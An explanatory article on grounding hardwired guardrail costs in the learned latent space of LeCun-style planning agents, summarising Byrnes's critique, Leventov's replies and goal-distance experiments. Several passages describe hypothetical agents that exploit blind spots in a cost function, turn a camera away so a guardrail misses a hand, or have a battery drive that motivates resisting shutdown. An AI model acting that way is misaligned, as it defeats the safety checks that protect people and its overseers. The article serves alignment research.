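# Grounding hardwired costs in the learned latent space of a planning AI

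## How a planner scores imagined futures with a fixed cost

Objective-driven AI is a design for artificial agents that choose their actions by search. The agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where different courses of action would lead, then takes the one whose predicted results score best on a set of cost functions. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described the design in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He has since promoted it as safer than the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots, arguing that engineers write some of the cost functions once and later learning does not change them.

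A cost of this kind takes as input a list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images or other sensor data. No engineer chose what those numbers represent. *Grounding* is whatever makes the cost respond to the thing in the world that its designer had in mind.

### One decision, from image to action

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a tray, and a person's hand rests on the table in between. A camera captures an image, x₀. A trained network called the *encoder* turns the image into a *latent state*, or *embedding*, z₀ = Enc(x₀), which is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that represents the situation. The *latent space* is the set of all lists the encoder can produce. The numbers have no labels like "hand" or "cup". Training determines what they respond to, and an object like a hand usually corresponds to a pattern across many of them.

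The *world model*, or *predictor*, is a second trained network that computes the next latent state from the current one and an action, zₜ₊₁ = Pred(zₜ, aₜ). The system feeds each output back in as the next input to turn a sequence of actions into an imagined trajectory z₁, z₂, …, zₙ. LeCun wants the predictor to be a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict the embedding of what comes next instead of its pixels. Such a model can ignore details that nobody could predict, like the exact ripples on the tea in the cup. Its training objective has no term for hands or harm. Training reduces prediction error and also increases the information content of the embeddings, because an encoder that mapped every image to the same list of numbers would make prediction perfect but useless.

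The costs come next. A *task cost* T is low when a state is close to what the agent should achieve at the moment (cup on tray). A *guardrail cost* G is high when a state is harmful whatever the task (gripper pressing on a hand). The total for a candidate sequence of n actions is a sum over the imagined steps, with a weight wₖ for each guardrail Gₖ:

J(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = Σₜ₌₁ⁿ [ T(zₜ) + Σₖ wₖ Gₖ(zₜ) ]

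The diagrams in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), the slides of a lecture at MIT, apply the task cost only to the last state and the guardrails to every state along the way. This is the same formula with T set to zero before step n. The difference makes sense because the arm may take any route to the tray, but a crushed finger counts against a plan at whatever step it happens.

With invented numbers for three plans, the arithmetic looks like this:

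| Plan | Task cost, summed | Guardrail cost, summed | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, brushing the hand | 3 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Around the hand | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay put | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With a weight of 1 on contact, the planner lets the arm brush the hand, because the detour would add more to the total cost than the contact does. With a weight of 10, the arm goes around. LeCun describes guardrails as constraints, and a strict constraint would reject the first plan whatever the weight. A weighted term only discourages contact, so someone has to set the weight high enough to prevent it.

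The *planner* is the search for the sequence with the lowest J. There are far too many sequences to try them all. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so that calculus can show in which direction to nudge each action to bring the total down. For costs with sudden jumps he suggests methods that need no gradients, such as tree search or dynamic programming. One gradient-free method that researchers often pair with learned world models is the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps:

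1. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor, compute its J, and keep the cheapest tenth or so.
3. Shift and narrow the distribution to fit the sequences that survived, then draw again.

After several rounds, the samples cluster around one low-cost plan, and the planner takes it. The method needs only scores, so it works with any cost that returns a number. It will just as readily settle on a plan that scores well only because the predictor or the cost is wrong in that region of the latent space. In the MIT slides, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain regions among the problems still to solve.

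The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, or the first few. It then takes a new image of the real table, encodes it and plans again, correcting the errors in its previous predictions. Control engineers call this cycle model-predictive control, and LeCun dates its use of forward models to the 1950s. In the classical version, an engineer writes the state variables by hand. The controller of a chemical plant, for example, has a variable for the tank's temperature, and a cost that rises when the temperature exceeds 90 degrees is computed directly from that variable. LeCun's design keeps the loop but replaces the hand-written variables with z.

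### The cost module

In the 2022 paper a *cost module* computes a single number, the "energy", which measures the agent's discomfort. The agent acts so as to keep the average energy low. LeCun builds the number from two halves:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

(His s is the output of the encoder, the same object as z.)

The *intrinsic cost* (IC) is a fixed, untrained function that scores how bad a state is for the agent. It encodes the agent's basic drives. For a robot, LeCun proposes terms for force overloads, dangerous heat, excessive power use and a low battery, and perhaps a term that makes a legged machine want to stand up and walk. He also proposes social drives that would make the machine find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

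TC is the *critic*, a network trained to predict future intrinsic cost (IC). During planning, a memory stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost. The critic later retrieves an old state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost from a later time, and training reduces the squared difference ‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖². Because IC supplies all the targets, the critic also learns IC's errors. With a good critic, the planner can run the world model for, say, twenty steps and use the critic to estimate the cost of the next five hundred instead of simulating them.

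Another module, the *configurator*, prepares all the others for the task at hand and sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. So "immutable" describes the individual functions ICᵢ, not their influence on behaviour. If the configurator set some uᵢ to zero, that drive would stop affecting behaviour even though its function had not changed.

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent behavioural collapse or an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The worry is presumably that an agent built to minimise its discomfort could do so by changing how it measures discomfort, which a fixed measure prevents.

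The frozen function takes as input either the current state of the world, as the perception module computes it, or a future state, as the world model predicts it. No instrument can measure the heat in a future that the agent is only imagining, and a JEPA predicts embeddings, not thermometer readings. So a cost used to compare plans has to work on embeddings, either directly or through a *readout* (also called a *probe*), a small function that engineers fit to extract one quantity, such as position or danger, from a latent state.

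### Safe "by design, not by fine-tuning"

In his talks, LeCun divides the costs by purpose. In his 2023 slides, the task objective measures divergence from the goal, and the guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". One diagram applies the scheme to a chatbot, which plans an embedding of its answer under a task cost and three guardrail costs for things such as factuality and toxicity. A language model then turns the embedding into words. According to LeCun, this removes the need for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which companies use people's ratings to fine-tune an LLM's answers.

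A year later, LeCun made the claim more firmly. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a Harvard lecture under the same title, asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The MIT slides end with guardrails that can make such systems safe, whereas the Harvard slides use the phrase "safe by construction". LeCun goes further in an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, saying that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

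An LLM produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and LeCun argues that this limits what fine-tuning can achieve. He gives each token a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent and n is 100, that probability is about 37 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and both assumptions look doubtful for models that check and revise their own work. But LeCun's structural point does not depend on the formula. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs rarer, while a planner scores every plan against the guardrails before it acts, including plans for situations that no trainer foresaw.

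How much safety this provides depends on conditions that the architecture alone does not guarantee. The predictor has to predict the harm, the search has to find a plan that avoids it, and the decision has to go through the planner. LeCun describes a second, reactive way of acting, "Mode-1", in which a policy network goes straight from s to an action without using the world model or the cost. The network learns to imitate the planner's earlier choices, which saves computation, but no guardrail scores its actions as it takes them. Even with perfect prediction and search, G has to be high for harmful outcomes, because a guardrail that responds to the wrong pattern in z will reliably make the planner avoid the wrong outcomes.

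For the alignment problem as a whole, the Harvard slides recommend trial and error in sandboxed systems. LeCun still held a similar view in October 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blamed recent break-ins by AI agents on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The slides also compare designing an AI's objectives to law-making, which has given people long practice in designing objectives for humans and superhuman entities. But statutes rely on readers who know what "injury" or "fire" refers to, while a cost function has only z as input.

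LeCun's company AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) has raised $1.03 billion to pursue this programme, at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says it aims to build agents that plan with learned world models "subject to safety guardrails". In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) presents robots that already plan with such models, but in the diagram of one of them, DINO-WM, the only cost is a distance to a target state. The guardrail costs appear in the lecture's general scheme, though they are no longer labelled "immutable".

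### A frozen function on a space that moves

LeCun freezes the intrinsic cost but not the representation it takes as input, which several parts of the design can change. While the agent acts, it can compare each prediction with what the camera shows next and adjust the world model. Gradients of the cost also flow back into the perception module, and LeCun intends them for learning as well as planning, so the cost can help reshape the perception it depends on. The configurator modulates the perception module to bring out whatever matters for the current task. The same table with the same hand on it might therefore get one latent state while the arm is serving tea and a different one while it is wiping up, even without retraining.

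A planner that works at several time scales has a separate learned representation at each level, and the higher levels keep less detail. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. A high level of the system plans in coarse states (reach the airport, catch a plane) and passes subgoals to a lower level, which plans how to get to the street and hail a taxi. The 2024 slides put guardrails at every level, so someone has to define harm in terms of each level's representation. The same slides also describe a future in which linguistic, cultural and interest groups fine-tune open base models to suit themselves while everyone shares the guardrail objectives. If the fine-tuning changes the encoder, those groups would be applying the same function to many different latent spaces.

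Freezing the encoder along with the cost would keep the latent space fixed, but the agent's perception would stop improving. If the encoder keeps training, a fixed cost can end up penalising the wrong thing. For example, an engineer might find that activation along one direction in the latent space grows as the gripper nears a hand, and write G to rise with it. The arm behaves well at first. After another month of training, the encoder represents the approach of a hand along a different direction, and the old direction tracks the brightness of the tablecloth. The predictor has trained along with the encoder and is as accurate as before, but the unchanged G now penalises bright tablecloths.

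## What the proposed costs would have to recognise

In the tablecloth example, an engineer had already found a direction in the latent space that tracked an approaching hand. Some of the costs LeCun proposes don't require finding such a direction, because a sensor on the robot measures the relevant quantity, but most of the costs meant to protect people do.

### Sensor costs and concept costs

A battery controller reports the battery's charge as a number, so a cost for low battery takes one line of code. For example, the function max(0, 20 − charge) is zero above 20 per cent charge and rises as the charge falls below that. Torque sensors, thermometers and power meters make costs for force overload, dangerous heat and power consumption just as easy to write. LeCun calls such readings "obvious proprioceptive measurements", and the costs computed from them are *sensor costs*.

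Even a sensor cost needs a readout to score imagined futures, but the robot can produce the training data itself by logging its charge next to each embedding as it works. LeCun suggests something similar in the 2022 paper with "prediction heads", small networks that learn to output task-relevant variables "easily derived from the data". He wants them to push the representation towards useful information, but they could also feed a cost.

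No instrument measures joy in a nearby human, so the agent has to infer it from faces, voices and circumstances. These cues can mislead, since people also smile out of politeness. A cost for something like joy is a *concept cost*, which means it depends on a category that people use and that someone has to locate in the learned representation.

| Cost LeCun proposes | What it has to detect | Kind |
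|---|---|---|
| Low battery, excessive power use | Charge, current | Sensor |
| Force overload, dangerous heat | Torque, temperature | Sensor |
| Standing up (legged robot) | Height and tilt of the body | Sensor |
| Curiosity | Outcomes the world model predicts badly | The agent's own prediction error |
| Company of humans | A person nearby | Concept |
| Praise | A person's approval of the agent | Concept |
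| Joy or pain in humans | What someone else feels | Concept |
| Wielding a dangerous tool | What an object is and what it could do | Concept |

LeCun gave more examples on LinkedIn in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He named subservience to humans and empathy, plus many simple, low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. To apply the knife rule, a robot needs to know where its arm is going, which its joint sensors help to establish. It also needs to recognise that it is holding a knife and that a person is nearby.

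Some of the proposed costs depend on concepts that are harder to recognise than others. Knives and people are visible objects, which networks recognise well. LeCun's Harvard slides report that DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, reaches 86.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. For this result, researchers froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its output. So a very simple function can often find an object category in an embedding that no one designed to contain it. Empathy and subservience have no comparable set of labelled pictures, and people would disagree about how to label many of them.

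LeCun's 2022 paper gives no function for the concept costs and doesn't define any of the terms ICᵢ(s) in the cost module's equations. In the section on the configurator, LeCun refers to "cost terms that implement safety guardrails" without naming any. He lists what is missing from the proposal, including a way to train the hierarchical world model and an account of the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part, but he does not list the content of the intrinsic cost.

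LeCun's wording about the cost also varies. In one passage of the paper he writes that the world model and the cost function are learned, although within the cost function the critic is learned and the intrinsic cost is not. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), Anna Dawid and LeCun call the intrinsic cost "immediately calculable" and contrast the design with reinforcement learning because "the cost function is known". This is true of a cost based on battery charge, but someone would first have to build the function for joy.

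### Byrnes's reconstruction

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, tried to fill this gap in May 2023, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He presents his version as a guess at what LeCun might have in mind and invites him to correct it. It has five steps:

1. Record video and sound from the robot while it does anything at all, say flailing around at random.
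2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with humans? Are nearby humans experiencing joy? Is it in the company of humans? Is a human praising it? Is a human in pain?
3. Combine the ratings in a weighted average, in which the first four count in favour and pain counts against.
4. Train a deep network to predict this combined score for any video frame. Byrnes calls the network the *Prosociality Score Model*.
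5. Freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost, next to the terms for pain and curiosity, so that a high score means a low cost.

The result is "hardwired" only in the sense that the network is trained first and then frozen. This satisfies LeCun's demand for immutability, since nothing the agent learns later can change the network.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it repeatedly. This scene could score highest on the first four questions and lowest on pain. He offers it as one of countless odd possibilities, not as a forecast. The network need not have made an error, because the people are present, full of praise and free of pain. A more accurate detector would not fix the problem, because the fault is in the five questions.

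Byrnes identifies two places where recognition would probably also fail. Both involve *out-of-distribution generalisation*, since a trained network tends to be much less reliable on inputs that don't resemble its training examples. The score model learns from early footage of a flailing robot, but has to judge whatever the agent meets later, perhaps years later in a hospital. The critic learns from intrinsic costs the agent has already incurred, but has to judge plans that resemble nothing in its past. Byrnes connects the score model's problem with *outer alignment* (whether the specified objective matches what the designers intended) and the critic's problem with *inner alignment* (whether the plans that appeal to the agent are the ones that do well on that objective). He adds that engineers who could interpret the critic's internal workings might correct it directly, without first perfecting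 the intrinsic cost.

Sensor costs avoid most of these recognition problems, but Byrnes argues that they create another danger, because an agent that has to keep its battery charged has a reason to seek power and resist shutdown.

### How search finds a cost's errors

Byrnes calls both generalisation problems *adversarial*, because the agent itself searches for the inputs on which the networks fail. In his example for the score model, an AI gets a low cost from watching films of happy people, so it starts to make its own films. While adjusting the settings, it discovers that certain textures push the score far above anything a real happy person produces. In his example for the critic, an AI can invent new technology and so has an enormous range of plans to choose from. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of some strange plan, a search for the lowest-cost plan is likely to select it.

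A small calculation shows how this works even without any cunning by the agent. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10, and the cost function misjudges each one by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. A random plan scores 10 on average, but the planner takes the lowest score it finds, and the lowest among 1,000 plans is about 6.8 on average. In the table's second calculation, one plan in a thousand is harmful in a way the cost function misses completely.

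| Plans compared | Average score of the cheapest (true cost 10) | Chance that at least one plan hits the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | over 99.9% |

Ordinary random errors do limited damage when plans really differ in quality. If true costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the winner among 1,000 plans has an expected score of about 2.8 and a true cost of about 4.2, which is worse than predicted but much better than a random plan. Blind spots are more serious. If the harmful plans that a cost function misses also score lower than all the others, a function that is right about 99.9 per cent of plans leads to harm in most searches over 1,000 plans. These figures assume that errors on different plans are independent. Similar plans tend to share their errors, so a real search has fewer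 independent chances of error than its number of plans suggests.

Whether the planner chooses a harmful plan that the guardrail misses depends on the form of the cost. In the earlier example with a guardrail weight of 10, the straight route past the hand cost 23 and the detour 6. If the gripper hides the fingers from the camera on one particular approach and the guardrail misses them, that route costs only 3, so the planner chooses it. If a penalty cannot fall below zero, missing the harm can remove the penalty but cannot add a reward, so the error matters only where the harmful plan is also quicker or easier. Social drives lack this protection if they work as rewards, and LeCun allows the intrinsic energy to be negative for pleasant states. The planner can then pursue a state that the score model wrongly rates as extreme joy, even when no task leads there.

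In LeCun's design, the planner can follow the gradient of the cost, so it doesn't have to find a blind spot by chance. Researchers also follow gradients to construct adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Unlike the researchers, who can change any pixel, the planner can change only its actions, so it can reach only the latent states that the world model predicts for some sequence of actions.

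A commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that an agent can also lower its cost by controlling what it perceives. The agent might plan to turn the camera away before its arm sweeps across the table. The predicted latent state could then contain no trace of a hand, so the guardrail would not penalise the plan.

One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple an AI's ability to learn new things and do research. LeCun, however, wants agents to seek out the unfamiliar. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that an agent that can tell one of its predictions is unreliable should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, which he calls a form of curiosity. Engineers could reconcile the two views by allowing exploration only in a sandbox and penalising uncertainty everywhere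 else. But a penalty on the world model's uncertainty would miss cases where the world model is quite certain which latent state will follow an action, even though the score model has never been tested on anything like that state.

### Pixels or latent variables

One reader objected that Byrnes had the input wrong, because the intrinsic cost takes latent variables rather than raw sensory data, and that this complicates some of the problems. The 2022 paper supports the reader's account of the input. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this possibility and that both generalisation problems would remain, although the score model's problem might become less severe. For example, an encoder that discards irrelevant detail might discard the textures that caused errors in a pixel-based score.

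On the other hand, Byrnes argued that people would find latent variables much harder to label. These variables may include information about how the AI is conceptualising what it sees. If it observes someone who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, the right label would depend on which aspect the AI is representing, and a human rater could not tell that from a list of several hundred numbers.

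An obvious workaround is to let people rate the video frame, then attach their rating to the frame's embedding. Another commenter proposed almost exactly this, suggesting a simple classifier trained on embeddings from a video predictor with a modest number of labelled clips. Byrnes agreed that this was good practice but said the hard problem was a different one.

The workaround also doesn't cover the states that matter most to a planner, because a JEPA predicts future states without generating frames for people to rate. A person can label what the robot has seen, and later what it sees after acting, but not the hundreds of predicted states it compares before choosing. The score model has to generalise from labelled encoded states to predicted ones, and no rater can check its scores for the plans the agent rejects.

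Byrnes ended his reply by asking how an intrinsic cost that is supposed to be immutable can read latent variables that self-supervised learning keeps changing, and said he was confused about this. A commenter had raised much the same difficulty under *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an earlier discussion of LeCun's paper. The commenter called the AI's world model potentially "a shifting inscrutable mess" and asked how anyone could reliably point to anything in it.

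### Leventov's replies

Roman Leventov, who had commented on drafts of the post, suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. He believed the idea was LeCun's but could no longer find it in the paper. People might then not need to interpret the inner workings of the networks that produce those states. Leventov did not know how to train the translators alongside the critic, but thought the problem could probably be solved.

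This is clearly useful for human oversight. An operator who reads "gripper presses on hand" in a description of the plan can stop the arm before it moves. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* expresses hope for a similar check on plans for catastrophic states, but acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to get around it.

Text is less helpful for grounding a cost. The translator is itself a network fitted to latent states, and people can train it only on scenes they have descriptions for. A cost based on its sentences also needs a function to decide which sentences describe harm. The planner would favour states that the translator wrongly describes as harmless. If the encoder changed, the translator would misread the new states, just as a frozen cost would.

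Leventov answered the question about immutability by saying that it is a matter of degree. He treated an "immutable" module as one that learns very slowly, only as fast as engineers release new versions. Engineers could also slow the world model's learning so that the critics, the translators and people's own understanding keep up with it. He thought the world model's high levels might have to stay nearly unchanged over any five-year period, to give the public time to adjust to a new kind of mind.

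LeCun is right that the relative speed matters, but a low learning rate limits only how fast the representation changes, not how far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direction representing an approaching hand turns steadily by 0.1 degrees a day. A cost frozen along the original direction picks up a share of the signal equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. That share is 80 per cent after a year and zero after 900 days. Slow learning gives someone time to refit the cost, but the function is then no longer immutable. Only the set of labelled examples and the people responsible for it stay fixed. That may be enough for LeCun's purpose of stopping the agent's own learning from altering its drives, but slow learning conflicts with his wish for a world model that corrects itself whenever a prediction fails.

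Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which builds on LeCun's hierarchical world model, H-JEPA, proposes an "Altruism Controller". The controller keeps statistics on how much social and self-interested terms contribute to the agent's choices in each kind of situation. If self-interest drives a plan to an unusual degree, the controller prompts the agent to reconsider at a higher level. This could catch a robot that puts its battery before a patient. It would not catch the film textures in Byrnes's example, because a plan that exploits an error in the score model would count as exceptionally altruistic. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change the "immutable" cost.

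In the same post, Leventov considers giving AIs direct access to data from brain implants, so that they could infer more directly whether a person is unhappy. This would move one concept cost closer to the sensors. Someone would still have to work out which patterns of neural activity mean unhappiness, and the signal would cover only people with implants. Leventov himself wonders whether such access might do more harm than good.

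For the remaining generalisation problems, Leventov imagines many extra critics that judge whether a plan reflects the disciplines of ethics, epistemology, game theory and other fields. He says that perhaps the biggest obstacle is that people do not agree on these disciplines. A commenter, apparently Byrnes, replied that he would still have no idea what code to write even if one person settled every disagreement.

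### LeCun's later statements

LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. The nearest thing to an answer is in his MIT slides of July 2023, two months after Byrnes's post, where he lists "Learning Cost Modules (Inverse RL)" among the problems to solve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an objective from the behaviour of experts who seem to be pursuing it. He suggests training the cost to be low on observed trajectories. Engineers could then record people handling knives carefully, without needing raters to score each frame.

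But recordings of careful people contain few examples of harm, so the training method needs a rule that assigns a high cost to things the experts never did. A rule that penalises everything unfamiliar would prevent the agent from doing anything new, and a more lenient rule would fail to penalise some harms. LeCun's 2022 paper also places the cost learned this way in the trainable critic, not in the intrinsic cost. If engineers froze it and moved it into the intrinsic cost, they would be repeating Byrnes's fifth step with demonstrations in place of ratings.

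LeCun accepts that a planner needs constraints. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a machine with an objective and no constraints will do stupid or damaging things to achieve it. In the 2026 conversation, James Manyika came close to the question of grounding when he said that searching in representation space presupposes some objective function. He was asking about science, where the objective is often unknown. LeCun replied by talking about curiosity, and neither of them mentioned guardrails.

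Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows whether this particular problem has a solution, and that finding one may take a long time even with experiments. If the rest of the programme succeeds first, people will know how to build capable agents that disregard human welfare but not agents that care about it. This is his answer to the defence that a position paper leaves nearly everything vague. A defender of LeCun could also say that engineers can find the right costs by trial and error, but that works only where failures are small and visible. For example, a missed hand in a test cell gives engineers a labelled example for the next version. Tests with a weak planner are poor evidence of how the same costs will work with a strong one. In the table above, the share of searches that reach the same cost function's blind spot rises from a tenth with 100 plans to nearly all with 10,000.

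In a 2025 LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun calls the guardrails the AI equivalent of "instinct or drives in animals and humans". This is his best evidence that such costs can exist, because evolution did produce parents who protect their young. Byrnes accepts a version of the argument and studies the brain for that reason. But LeCun also observes, as The Decoder reports, that humans and many other species end up nurturing helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. An inherited drive to care for offspring therefore also responds to other animals, much as Byrnes's frozen score model might respond to a film of happy people.

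## Costs measured as distance to an encoded goal

Robots already plan with JEPA world models, typically by minimising a cost that requires no description of the task. An engineer photographs the finished state, for example a cup standing on a tray, and the system runs the photograph through the same encoder that processes its camera images. The task cost of a plan is the distance in latent space between the last predicted state and the encoded photograph.

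Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use the squared Euclidean distance:

C(ẑ_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where z_g = Enc(o_g)

Here o_g is the goal image and ẑ_H is the predictor's latent state at the end of an H-step plan. The cost is the sum of the squared differences between ẑ_H and the encoding of o_g. The model, also called LeWorldModel, has 15 million parameters and uses 192 numbers for each latent state. It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards or task labels. To stop the encoder from mapping all images to one point, a training term called SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

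V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), measures cost as the L1 distance to the encoded goal, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Its encoder learned from a large collection of videos and was then frozen while the predictor learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings. The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in those recordings. Given a goal picture, the arms moved to the right place in every trial, grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and grasped a box in 25 per cent.

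This kind of cost seems to avoid the grounding problem, because the designer supplies a photograph of the goal instead of a definition. The designer doesn't have to find the direction in latent space that means "cup". The encoder's pattern for a cup on a tray should appear in both the encoded photograph and the predicted outcome of a successful plan. A new task needs only a new photograph, and if engineers retrain the encoder, they can encode the stored photograph again.

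But the photograph determines only where the cost is zero. A planner mostly compares states that are not the goal, and their costs depend on how the encoder happens to arrange them. The formula also weights every direction in the latent space equally, whatever that direction represents.

### A planner that moves away from its goal

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of this problem. It studies LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to move to the position shown in a goal picture, in an arena divided by a wall with a door. This is the simplest task that Maes and colleagues tried, yet their model did worse on it than older systems. They suggested that such simple data might not fill the 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution that SIGReg is designed to produce.

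Singh used an 18-million-parameter reproduction of the model. Its planner predicts 25 steps ahead and runs the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds, with 300 candidate plans per round. It reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away in a recorded episode, but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away.

The predictor seemed likely to be at fault, since errors accumulate over a long imagined trajectory. To test it, Singh ran it along recorded actions and compared its output with the encoded images of what happened. After 75 steps, three times the planner's longest horizon, the predictor was still useful, with only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

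Singh then checked the cost on its own, without any planning, by encoding pictures of the dot at known positions and comparing 7,140 pairs.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The overall correlation between the two distances is 0.426. Latent distance rises clearly over the first 40 units, is almost flat by about 80 and falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance, and it can lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started, which fits this pattern.

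Singh does not explain why the distance flattens. The plateau in the table is close to √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6, the typical distance between two points drawn independently from a standard normal distribution in 192 dimensions. This may mean that beyond about 60 units, the encodings of two pictures of the same arena are about as far apart as those of two pictures chosen at random.

The embedding still contained the dot's position. Singh fitted a linear readout on 350 embeddings and tested it on 150 others. It recovered the position with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect, and an average error of 1.7 units. The distance that the planner minimised made poor use of this information.

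### Changing only the cost

Singh then tried two other costs, leaving the encoder, the predictor and the search unchanged. The first is the distance between the positions decoded from the imagined state and the goal. The second is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two states. It was trained on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode, without position labels.

| Cost | Correlation with true distance | Cost across the wall relative to the same distance within a room | Distant goals reached |
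|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The learned cost led to the best plans, although it predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions do. The middle column suggests why. Two points on opposite sides of the wall may be close together, but the dot has to go through the door to get from one to the other. This takes extra steps in the recordings, so the learned cost is 24 per cent higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in one room, while latent distance is 4 per cent lower. Singh concludes that a planning cost should measure how hard a state is to reach rather than how near it is.

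The evidence supports the general diagnosis more strongly than this ranking. On the same 50 episodes, the original cost succeeded only 13 times, while the two new costs succeeded 44 and 49 times. The difference between the two new costs could partly be chance.

The ranking also reversed when Singh repeated the test on LeWorldModel's released weights. The planner reached 14 per cent of distant goals using latent distance, 70 per cent using decoded position and 34 per cent using the learned cost. This happened because the small network had learned from encodings of real frames, but the planner applied it to states imagined by the predictor. The mismatch raised the network's average error by only 3 per cent on Singh's own model. With the less accurate released predictor, the error rose by 74 per cent, from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. Training the network on imagined states as well cut the increase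 to 11 per cent, and the 34 per cent success rate already includes that correction. The linear readout was much less affected by the inaccurate predictions.

This matters for guardrails as well as goals, because the same shift from real to predicted states would affect Byrnes's score model. A test on real images alone could miss a serious loss of accuracy, and would have missed one here if Singh had examined only one model.

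Singh also compared four trained models and found that the planner reached more of the distant goals when latent distance tracked true distance better. However, four models is a small sample, each was trained only once, and several training settings differed between them. Singh adds that models with more accurate predictions succeeded less often, but the reported data does not fully support this. Singh gives prediction errors for three of the models, and the model with the fewest successes had the middle error. All the experiments use one simple environment, so they cannot show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

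Other groups have since found similar failures on other tasks and with other encoders. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) planned with I-JEPA, an encoder pretrained on ordinary images. In their version of the two-room task, the planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the starting room but only 6 of 25 in the other.

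### Why latent distance misleads

Suppose an encoder arranges its latent states along three quarters of a circle with radius 1. The goal is at one end, and the agent can move only along the arc.

| Position on the arc | Distance along the arc | Straight-line distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 270° (far end) | 4.71 | 1.41 |

An agent at the far end has a lower cost than one at 180°, although it has much further to go. If it sets off towards the goal, its cost rises from 1.41 to 2 and does not fall below 1.41 until it has passed 90°. A planner that cannot predict that far ahead will therefore stay where it is.

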